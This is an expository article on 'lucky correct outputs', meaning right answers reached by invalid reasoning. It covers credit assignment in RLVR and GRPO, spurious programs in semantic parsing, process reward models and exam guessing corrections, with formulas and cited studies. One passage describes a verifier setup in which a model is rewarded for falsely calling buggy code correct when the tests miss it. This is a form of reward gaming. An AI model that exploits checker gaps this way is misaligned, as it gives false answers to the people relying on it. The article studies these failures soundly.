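# Lucky correct outputs and credit assignment in interpretability and reward learning

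## What a lucky correct output is

A language model (a program that continues a text one word fragment at a time) is given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and correctly adds "Sweden". It may be right because training stored this fact about Lindgren, a Swedish children's author, in its weights. Or it may be right because the name sounds Swedish and most people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden, in which case it could have given the same answer about someone who never existed. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) found that the processing inside the model differs between these cases, even though the output is the same.

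A lucky correct output has the right final answer, but the process that produced it was not a valid way to reach that answer. An example is answering "Sweden" when asked where Lindgren was born because the name sounds Swedish. The output doesn't have to be random to be lucky, and this rule may well give "Sweden" every time. It is lucky because the rule happens to be right for Lindgren, though it would be wrong for Charles Lindbergh, who was born in Detroit.

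Lucky answers matter because much AI research treats right answers as evidence. Developers train models by rewarding right answers, and interpretability researchers often select cases where the model was right and ask which internal parts produced the answer. Both groups are doing credit assignment, which means deciding which actions, steps or internal parts caused a result and how much each contributed. If the answer was right by luck, they credit whatever happened to produce it.

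In training, the difficulty comes from feedback that arrives only at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, examines how to tell which word fragments, reasoning steps or tool calls were responsible when the only feedback is that the model solved the problem. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, not on how the model reached it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, summarises the approach as "check the destination, skip the path". The approach is attractive because nobody has to write out a correct path for the model to copy, but it gives a sound derivation and a lucky one the same reward if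 they reach the same answer.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, also has a version of this problem. Attribution means measuring how much each input, component or connection contributed to an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer).

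### Three sources of luck, and one thing that isn't luck

The simplest source of lucky correct outputs is a chance guess. A model with no information about a four-option question will pick the right option about a quarter of the time, and may pick a different option if asked again.

A shortcut, such as the name rule, is more stable. It is a cue or rule that gives right answers on the inputs tested but fails on other inputs of the same task. Shortcuts also occur in hard scientific problems without multiple-choice options. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that used a shortcut instead of the step a problem was meant to test. In physics, 66% of the cases they flagged involved guessing the form of a formula and then fitting or checking it. In chemistry, 60% involved proposing a plausible answer and checking that it fitted the given facts, without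 ruling out the alternatives.

Some outputs are correct because their errors cancel or don't affect the final answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected several types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. A model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|. A model reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. A model assumes without argument that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle of maximal area in that problem is equilateral.

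Some real cases are hard to classify. The "miracle steps" in that paper's title are places where a muddled derivation suddenly produces the correct expression. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They suspect that the model had memorised some of these answers during its original training. If so, a remembered answer replaced the failed derivation, and the written errors didn't cancel out. That makes it a shortcut, because the remembered answer wouldn't help on the same problem with different numbers.

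All of these differ from a verifier false positive, in which the checker accepts an output that is wrong by the intended standard. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "BUGGY", it can supply an input on which the function fails, and a test can confirm the failure. If it answers "CORRECT", the reward depends only on whether the function passes the available tests, so the model is rewarded for answering "CORRECT" on every buggy program that the tests miss. Those answers are false, and better tests would expose them. But better answer-checking cannot detect a lucky correct output, because the answer is right. Mang and colleagues use "false positive" differently, to mean a right answer with unsound reasoning.

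### The lucky share

How many right answers are lucky depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the model reasons validly on a question, a the chance of a right answer given valid reasoning, and b the chance of a right answer given invalid reasoning. A right answer then arrives by the valid route with probability pa and by an invalid route with probability (1 − p)b. The lucky share, the fraction of correct outputs that are lucky, is the invalid part over the total:

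```
lucky share = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)
```

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) splits the chance of a reward in the same way and calls the (1 − p)b part "spurious rewards".

If valid reasoning always succeeds on four-option questions (a = 1) and invalid reasoning amounts to a blind guess (b = 0.25), then at p = 0.4 the lucky part is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 out of a total of 0.55, a lucky share of 27%. At p = 0.1 the lucky part is 0.225 out of 0.325, or 69%. The table also covers two higher values of p and ten-option questions.

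| p | Accuracy, four options | Lucky share, four options | Lucky share, ten options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 77.5% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 27% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 32.5% | 69% | 47% |

So contamination is worst where competence is lowest, because the ratio of lucky to earned answers is (1 − p)/p times b/a. Lowering p from 0.4 to 0.1 raises (1 − p)/p from 1.5 to 9.

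The lucky share over a whole set of questions can be very different from the share on its harder questions. Suppose that half the questions have p = 0.7 and the other half p = 0.1. The mean is 0.4 and the overall lucky share is 27%, as before, but the share is 10% on the easier half and 69% on the harder half. The harder half is presumably where a developer most wants the model to learn.

The weak point in the example is b = 0.25. Guo and colleagues model b as a mixture:

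```
b = (1 − λ)s + λ/n
```

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite flawed reasoning. s is higher when the wrong options are easy to dismiss and lower when they match a common misconception, which can take b below the guessing rate. For example, with λ = 0.5 and four options, b is 0.425 when s = 0.6 and 0.175 when s = 0.1. At p = 0.4, the lucky shares are then 39% and 21%.

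Questions with open-ended answers have a smaller b, though not as small as a count of possible answers would suggest. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. In the no-reasoning test by Mang and colleagues, the top 64 candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems across four benchmarks, including AIME. Blind guessing alone can't explain these rates, but they aren't estimates of b, because a model gives one answer, not 64.

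The value of b also changes as models improve. Ren and colleagues report that the share of correct answers resting on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models and was highest for GPT-4.1, the least accurate. The formula predicts a higher share for less accurate models, but the pattern is loose, partly because weaker models' shortcuts lead to a right answer less often, although they take more of them. GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a right answer only 7% of the time, while the paper's figures imply about 43% for Claude Opus 4.7.

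### The same problem in exams

Nobody observes p directly. What a test gives is accuracy, and getting from accuracy back to p is a problem that educational testers took up when multiple-choice exams came into wide use. Their answer was the correction for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as

```
FS = R − W/(C − 1)
```

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones, C the number of choices per question, and FS the corrected score. An examinee with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-choice test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The logic is that 12 wrong answers are what 15 blind guesses would typically leave behind, along with 3 lucky hits, so 3 points come off. In the terms used above, the lucky share is 3/25, or 12%.

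If the examinee answers every question, this correction inverts the lucky-share model. With a = 1 and b = 1/C, the corrected score divided by the number of questions equals p. For example, an accuracy of 55% on four-option questions gives 0.55 − 0.45/3 = 0.4.

The correction rests on the assumption that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the choices. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this "usually totally implausible". Somebody who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-choice questions, and then guesses, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong. That gives a corrected score of 1⅔, whereas the assumption implies an average of zero for somebody who knows none of the answers. Somebody with a firm misconception, by contrast, does worse than chance.

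Even where the assumption holds, the correction adjusts only total scores. It doesn't identify which answers were lucky, as credit assignment would require, and an examinee who guesses unusually well still benefits. Frary points out that when nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected scores are a linear rescaling of the raw ones, so the correction doesn't change the ranking of examinees, or of models that answer every question.

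Item response theory, which models the chance that a person of a given ability answers a given question correctly, handles guessing question by question. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, sets out the three-parameter version. Writing k for how sharply the question separates strong from weak examinees and d for its difficulty (the usual letters are a and b, which already have another meaning here), the chance of a right answer at ability θ is

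```
P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−1.7k(θ − d)])
```

The chance of a right answer never falls below the guessing parameter c, however weak the examinee. If L is the fraction 1/(1 + exp[…]), the formula rearranges to L + (1 − L)c, which is the denominator of the lucky share with p = L, a = 1 and b = c. One question in Harris has k = 1.12, d = 1.21 and c = 0.12. An examinee at θ = 1 has a 47% chance of getting it right. If we read L as the chance of really solving the question, 15% of right answers at θ = 1 are lucky, compared with 89% at θ = −1.

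That reading of L and c depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that one underlying ability explains all the answers, which Harris says is "seldom, if ever, met in realistic testing situations". The second is that c is the same for everyone who takes the question. Estimating c is also hard. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that c describes how often an examinee of infinitely low ability would answer correctly, and no such examinee exists, so any estimate is an extrapolation. Estimates tend to fall below the blind-guessing rate, probably because weak examinees choose attractive wrong options.

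Wright (1995), in *3PL IRT or Rasch?*, objected to using a floor at all, arguing that most examinees don't make lucky guesses and that the floor lowers the scores of weak examinees who knew the answer. Wright preferred to remove the few obvious lucky guesses from the data and leave everyone else's scores alone. This seems fairer to individual examinees, but it works only if lucky answers are easy to spot.

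### When a heuristic counts as competence

The discussion so far assumes that someone can say which processes are valid. Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, gives an example of why that is hard. An examinee is asked how many primes there are below 20 and counts nine, wrongly including 1. Nine is not among the options, which are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190. The examinee knows there are several primes but fewer than 20, and so picks 8, which is correct. Traditionally, this counts as guessing because the examinee's knowledge was incomplete. Han calls it problem solving with partial knowledge, keeps the word "guess" for blind choice, and would fix the model's c parameter at one over the number of options.

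AI researchers also disagree about whether eliminating answer choices is legitimate. Guo and colleagues treat eliminating weak options as a shortcut that training should block, while Ren and colleagues list eliminating explicit answer choices among the benign techniques. Ren and colleagues call a method a shortcut if it replaces the ability the problem targets, so the same technique can be legitimate in one problem and a shortcut in another. Some of their verdicts are debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the right six, and the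 search would work on other problems of this form too. The model avoided what the problem-setters wanted to test, which is a fair complaint about the benchmark score, but it wasn't lucky in the way that the Lindgren answer may have been.

A heuristic has a decent claim to be competence, however inelegant, if it works on every input the task is meant to cover, but it is a shortcut if it works only on the inputs someone happened to test. For example, striking out digits shared by the numerator and denominator looks like an absurd way to reduce fractions, yet it works on four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), leaving aside trivial cases such as 10/20. It would score 100% on a test made up of those four. Its success there counts as luck only because people who ask for a reduced fraction want a method that works on fractions in general.

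The choice of range can change the numbers a great deal, especially when the heuristic is good. Suppose half of a model's birthplace answers come from stored facts that are always right, and half come from a name rule that is right for 95% of the people tested, giving an accuracy of 97.5%. If the task is meant to include people like Lindbergh, the name rule is invalid and 49% of the right answers are lucky. If an application only needs a likely nationality for a name, the rule is a reasonable method and the lucky share is zero. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but p and the lucky share are undefined until someone specifies which inputs the task includes.

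## How outcome rewards reinforce a lucky answer

In RLVR, a training algorithm turns the checker's verdicts into changes to the model's weights. One standard choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A single update works like this:

1. The model writes several complete answers (rollouts) to the same question, often eight or sixteen.
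2. The checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that every token (word fragment) in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

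If a fraction m of the group is correct, the advantages are approximately, as *SPPO* (2026) derives,

```
correct rollout:   +√((1 − m)/m)
wrong rollout:     −√(m/(1 − m))
```

A lucky rollout goes through these steps like any other. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) includes an example from a small model. The question asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. In this region, x + y and z are each at most 4, so it is a prism with a base of area 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. The model instead described a square with corners at (0, 0, −8) and (0, −8, 0), which are outside the region. It gave the square's area as 256 instead of 128, multiplied by 1/8 without justification, and got 32.

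Suppose this rollout is in a group of eight. In one case, two other rollouts also reach 32, by valid reasoning. In the other case, no other rollout reaches 32.

| | Three correct out of eight | One correct out of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean reward | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.484 | 0.331 |
| Advantage of each correct rollout | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of each wrong rollout | −0.77 | −0.38 |

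When the two sound rollouts also reach the correct answer, the flawed rollout gets the same advantage as they do, +1.29. When it is the only correct one, it gets +2.65. Because GRPO doesn't score individual reasoning steps, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, the advantage applies to every token in the rollout, including those that put a corner at (0, 0, −8). In the second case, a rollout that described the prism correctly but got the last multiplication wrong would get −0.38.

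These figures are per rollout, and the total for the question behaves differently. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the group's combined update equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. A rollout's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that rollout more probable. The standard deviation is 0.33 for the question with one correct rollout and 0.48 for the question with three, so the first question counts for less overall. But its one correct rollout gets the whole upward push of 0.33, while each of the three gets only 0.16.

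If all eight rollouts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. So a question that the model can't solve contributes only if a rollout gets the right answer by luck. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions will get at least one right answer in 90% of groups of eight. If a model using flawed reasoning gets the right answer only once in 100 attempts, as it might on an open-ended question, this happens in 8% of groups.

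Lucky rollouts also receive a disproportionate share of the credit. In the earlier example of four-option questions, where half had p = 0.7 and half had p = 0.1, lucky rollouts made up 27% of correct rollouts. With groups of eight, they would receive about 42% of the positive advantage, because most of them come from the harder half, where each correct rollout receives a larger advantage.

This comes mainly from subtracting the mean, which favours successes on hard questions, rather than from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, still gives 43% in the same example. The division matters more when successes are rare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving it out shrinks the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight by nearly a factor of 3. With three successes, the factor is about 2.

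### Evidence from training runs

The arithmetic assumes that luck is more common on hard questions, and Chen and colleagues found signs of this. They took only rollouts with correct answers and had another model, GPT-5-mini, score the reasoning from 0 to 5. Scores were higher on questions that the model had often solved before training than on those it had rarely solved.

But a large advantage doesn't guarantee that the model learns to give the rewarded answer. Of the questions that Chen and colleagues' smallest model initially solved less than 10% of the time, 26% improved steadily in training. Another 30% earned rewards at some point but were still below 10% at the end. The researchers then forced one correct and seven wrong rollouts into each group, replaying earlier successes where necessary. This gave the correct rollout an advantage of +2.65, but the stuck questions still didn't improve.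 Their gradients had little in common with those of other questions, so training on other questions didn't help either. In longer runs, rewards on some of the stuck questions did jump, but accuracy on held-out problems fell at the same time, which looks like memorisation.

So the model does not promptly learn from every lucky answer, but there is some evidence that lucky answers affect the model as a whole. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions that combine images and text, rewarding only the final answer. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on a stricter measure, which also requires the reasoning to be consistent with the answer, stayed the same. A large increase in right answers with inconsistent reasoning offset the gain.

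### Spurious programs in semantic parsing

Researchers met this problem in semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into programs that a computer can run, years before anyone trained language models this way. Writing the right program for every training sentence takes a lot of work, so researchers often supplied only the result that the program should produce.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, worked with instructions for rearranging small worlds, such as a row of people in coloured shirts and hats. In one example, the man in the yellow hat has to move to the left of a woman in blue. Both of these programs produce the right arrangement:

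```
correct:    move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))
spurious:   move(hasShirt(red), 1)
```

By chance, the man is wearing a red shirt and position 1 is to the woman's left. A program that gives the right result without capturing the meaning of the sentence is called spurious, and it is a kind of lucky correct output. If the model gets credit for this program, it learns that "man in the yellow hat" means somebody with a red shirt. Guu and colleagues found that, on average, at least 1,600 programs per training example gave the right result, and almost all were spurious.

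Their analysis explains which of these programs training will favour. For one example, the gradient is a sum over programs z:

```
Σ q(z) · R(z) · ∇ log p(z)
```

R(z) is 1 if program z gives the right result and 0 otherwise, p(z) is the model's probability of writing the program, and ∇ log p(z) is the change in the model's weights that makes it more probable. q(z) is how much the program counts in the update. In policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes GRPO, q(z) equals p(z) because the model samples programs in proportion to their probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, about 99% of the update goes towards the spurious program, even though both earn the same reward.

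Spurious programs often start out more probable than correct ones because they are short. In the model's notation, the spurious program above has four tokens and the correct one has six. If the model picked each token at random from ten possibilities, the shorter program would be 100 times as likely. Training then widens the gap, because the model mostly tries programs to which it already assigns high probability.

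GRPO doesn't remove this bias. It treats all successes in a group equally, but that doesn't help a correct program that is rarely sampled. If the spurious program has a probability of 10% and the correct one 0.1%, a group of eight samples will include the spurious program 57% of the time and the correct one 0.8% of the time.

The main alternative at the time was maximum marginal likelihood, which maximises the logarithm of the total probability of all programs that give the right result. Its weight q(z) is p(z) divided by that total. The weights for each example therefore add up to 1, no matter how rarely the model succeeds on it, so hard examples count as much as easy ones. But in the 100-to-1 case, the spurious program still gets 99% of the example's weight.

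Guu and colleagues changed both the search for programs and the weights given to successful ones. The usual search method, beam search, builds programs token by token and keeps only the most probable partial programs at each step. They replaced some of these choices with random ones so that improbable programs could also be kept. They also raised the weights to a power β and rescaled them. With β = 1 the weights stay the same, with β = 0.25 a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes about 3 to 1, and with β = 0 all successful programs count equally.

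Random search helped in all three of their domains. In the one with people and hats, it raised accuracy after five instructions from 20.1% to 33.5%, while making the ordinary search four times as wide lowered accuracy from 20.1% to 13.9%. Equal weights had mixed effects, raising accuracy in that domain from 33.5% to 42.4% but lowering it from 34.3% to 23.5% in a domain with simpler programs. The complete system reached 46.2% with people and hats, compared with 33.9% for REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, and 32.5% for maximum marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search. Its accuracy was 8 points higher than that of REINFORCE in another domain and level with it in the third.

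Equal weights help even though most successful programs are spurious. Guu and colleagues suggest that this is because spurious programs differ from example to example while correct ones agree, so some of the bad credit cancels. Their accuracy figures don't measure how often programs were still right by luck, because any program with the right result counts as right. But they also examined what the models had learned. On one training example, a model trained with ordinary maximum marginal likelihood put 89% of its probability on a single spurious program that identified a person by position. On test examples, this model referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat. The model trained with the new method learned to use all three.

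The choice between the two objectives has since returned in RLVR. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE climbs the probability of a correct answer itself, while training only on sampled successes climbs something close to its logarithm, as maximum marginal likelihood does. GRPO is in between, climbing roughly the arcsine of the square root. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves towards the logarithm by dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The effect on a lone success is large:

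| Rule | Advantage as one of three successes in eight | Advantage as the only success in eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.29 | 2.65 |
| Divide by the mean (maximum likelihood) | 1.67 | 7.00 |

Extra credit for rare successes makes sense when they are genuine, because they are then the most useful samples in the batch. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, and in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO brought the hardest quarter of questions to a 99% success rate while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. But the simulation has no lucky answers, because it models each question as a single probability of success, and answers to competition mathematics are fairly hard to guess. On questions with guessable answers, the same rule would multiply the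 credit for correct guesses.

Davis and Recht point out that these objectives all have the same optimum, which is to put all the probability on answers that the checker accepts. A model that was always right by luck would therefore score as well as one that was always right through sound reasoning.

### Multiple-choice questions and their wrong options

Multiple-choice questions suit RLVR because their answers are easy to check automatically, even in fields such as medicine where few other automatic checks exist. But they also make lucky answers common. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a medical model they trained with GRPO on only multiple-choice questions. The model sometimes reached the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, though they don't report how often.

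One response to lucky guessing is to remove the answer options. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to open-ended ones. The developers of a third, Nemotron-CrossThink, converted the questions that made sense without options and dropped the rest. Removing the options makes guessing much harder, but it also loses questions that depend on them, such as "which of the following is not...", and rewriting a question can change its meaning.

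Guo and colleagues argue for keeping the answer options and improving them. Their formula for lucky answers implies that adding options, or making the wrong ones (distractors) more tempting, should make lucky answers less likely. They tested each change separately.

To test the effect of the number of options, the researchers took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark, and randomly removed wrong answers to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. Training with more options makes lucky guesses rarer, but matching the test format mattered more. On ten-option tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.6% after ten-option training and 52.4% after two-option training. On two-option tests, it scored 77.0% after ten-option training and 80.3% after two-option training. Part of the reason is that models trained on two options choose A and B too often, even when there are ten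 options.

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which may also reduce the benefit of adding answer options. For a model that guesses blindly, going from four options to ten cuts the number of lucky answers by 60%. In groups of eight, it cuts the total positive advantage those answers receive by only about 45%, because each correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. This can't fully explain the result, because Guo and colleagues trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

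To test the effect of distractor strength, they kept two options and varied which distractor remained. They measured strength by sampling eight answers from a model and counting how often it chose each distractor. Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% on the ten-option test after training with the weakest distractor and 46.98% with the strongest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 49.36% and 53.22%. Blind guessing succeeds half the time in all of these conditions, so it can't explain the gaps. The damage came from weak distractors, since a random distractor did almost as well as the strongest, at 46.66% for Qwen2-7B.

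Rewarded shortcuts are one explanation for that damage. With weak distractors, the models wrote shorter answers, which suggests they were skipping the reasoning. But the share of questions they answered correctly in every rollout also rose quickly, and a group of rollouts with no wrong answers produces no update. Weak distractors may have done harm by rewarding shortcuts, by leaving the models little to learn from, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

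Guo and colleagues then tried rewriting distractors in a set of medical exam questions. Over seven rounds, a language model wrote replacements for distractors that never fooled the model in training, and then for the ones that fooled it least. A check threw out replacements that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". They compared this with three ways of making the questions open-ended, averaging accuracy over five medical tests:

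| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before RLVR) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Open-ended, options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Open-ended, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Open-ended, reworded by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Rewritten distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Rewriting the distractors gained 1.7 and 2.5 points over the original options, and 1.7 and 1.0 points over the best open-ended version. These gains are modest, and four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which favours training in that format. The fifth, PubMedQA, asks for short answers. On that test, all three open-ended versions beat rewritten distractors by about a point for Llama-3.1-8B, but rewritten distractors still did better for Qwen2-7B. A developer whose model will mostly answer open-ended questions therefore has less reason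 to keep the options.

Accuracy is only an indirect measure of luck, so Guo and colleagues also used a model, with human verification, to look for spurious rewards, meaning rewards for correct answers with flawed reasoning. Adding options didn't reliably improve accuracy, but it reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. Rewriting the distractors reduced the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

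## Credit for the steps inside a correct response

Better questions make lucky responses rarer, but even a good response can contain steps that did not help reach the answer. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) give an example in *VinePPO*. A model has to find a/b, where a and b are nonzero real numbers and (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. It announces that it will expand the product, expands it correctly, sets the real part 2a + 7b to zero, and gets −7/2. The researchers found which step mattered by restarting the model from different points in this response. Its chance of finishing correctly was 40% at the start, still 40% after the announcement, and 100% after the expansion.

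GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a wrong step that the model later corrected or never used would get the same credit as the expansion. Wrong steps also appear in failed responses, which lower their probability again, but the reward for this response doesn't distinguish them from the step that solved the problem.

### Sampling continuations from a step

VinePPO turns the restarts into a training method. At each step, the model writes K continuations (nine by default), and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value V of that point. A step's advantage is the change in value:

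```
V = correct continuations / K
advantage of a step = V after the step − V before the step
```

In the example, the expansion gets +0.6 and every other step gets zero. The advantages always add up to the final reward minus the starting value, here 1 − 0.4, so the method divides a fixed total among the steps.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 46.0% with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the value of each point in a response. The comparison with PPO is cleaner because VinePPO changes only how those values are estimated. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

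Sampling takes a lot of compute. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update, though VinePPO still passed PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed far fewer updates. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) consider sampling too compute-intensive for long chains of reasoning. In *RREDCoT*, they instead compute how much each segment raises the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution, without generating extra text.

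But both methods measure whether a step makes the right answer more likely, and a lucky step does that too. In the earlier response about the volume of a prism, the model wrongly found an area of 256 and then multiplied by 1/8 for no reason, giving the correct 32. If the model's chance of success was 40% at the start, 10% after the wrong area, and 100% after the multiplication, then the wrong area gets −0.3, as it should. But the unjustified multiplication gets +0.9, more than the +0.6 that a sound key step earned in the first example. The accuracy figures can't show how often this happens, because they measure only final answers.

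### Process reward models

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. It needs examples of good and bad steps, and human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated labels automatically by defining a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They sampled N continuations from each step and tried two kinds of label:

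```
hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0
soft label = correct continuations / N
```

A wrong step therefore gets a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation recovers from it by correcting the mistake, ignoring it, or making a second mistake that cancels it. If 10% of continuations recover, a wrong step has a 34% chance of getting this label with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with 160 steps from grade-school problems that they had marked by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. They attribute the decline to false positives.

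Using few continuations causes the opposite error. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed, all four of four continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step will be labeled bad. No number of continuations fixes both errors, because the wrong step and the correct one have the same success rate.

Wang and colleagues present one example solution as correct even though it contains a wrong step, which the reward model scored 0.85 out of 1. The problem concerns an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference, but the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The solution still reaches the right difference, −3, probably because the two sums differ by the seventh term, 18 + 6d, so any error in the first sum cancels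 out.

Automatic labels did help in training. Rewarding each step with this model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a reward model that scored only whole responses. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, examined whether such models can also find errors. The team trained reward models on step labels from three sources and gave them two tests. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and the score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight responses, and only the final answer counts.

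| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Sampled continuations gave the worst labels for finding errors and, by a small margin, the best for picking answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that continuation labels train a value model, which predicts future success, while a process reward model should evaluate whether the current step is correct. The best-of-8 test doesn't expose this difference, because marking down a lucky response doesn't improve a reward model's result, and makes it worse if the model then picks a sound-looking response with a wrong answer. Four of the published reward models they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than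 40% of responses, which suggests that these models were mostly scoring the answer.

The gap is widest for responses with a right answer and a wrong step. In 259 such responses to olympiad-level problems, a model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error 1.2% of the time, and one trained on human labels found it 28.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did better by keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. In their comparison, this kept about 40% of the data and performed as well on ProcessBench as the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on a larger filtered set found the error in 56.0% of the 259 responses. This is perhaps surprising, since the filter presumably discards many lucky responses, in which the judge finds an error but the continuations still reach the right answer.

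Even that model missed 44% of the errors. Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *SCAN* (2025) describes continuation labels as noisy and compute-intensive, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for these models.

### Judging the reasoning

A second model can read the response and look for errors, instead of working back from outcomes. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a judge into RLVR. It defines a flawed positive as a rollout with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. Flawed positives overlap with lucky responses but aren't the same. The arithmetic-sequence solution is a flawed positive even though its slip was irrelevant. A correct guess with no written reasoning is lucky but isn't a flawed positive,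 because it contains no invalid step.

With the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge, flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of correct rollouts in three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. During ordinary RLVR training, the accuracy of one of the smaller models rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed near 30%.

A constant share means that flawed successes grew as fast as sound ones. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%. Flawed successes then grow from 12% to 18% of all rollouts, and sound ones from 28% to 42%. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the chance of a right answer given invalid reasoning (b in the earlier formula) rises from 17% to 31%. The model would be getting better at reaching right answers through invalid reasoning as well as through valid reasoning. The judge may also account for part of the constant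 share, if it wrongly flags a fixed proportion of sound responses.

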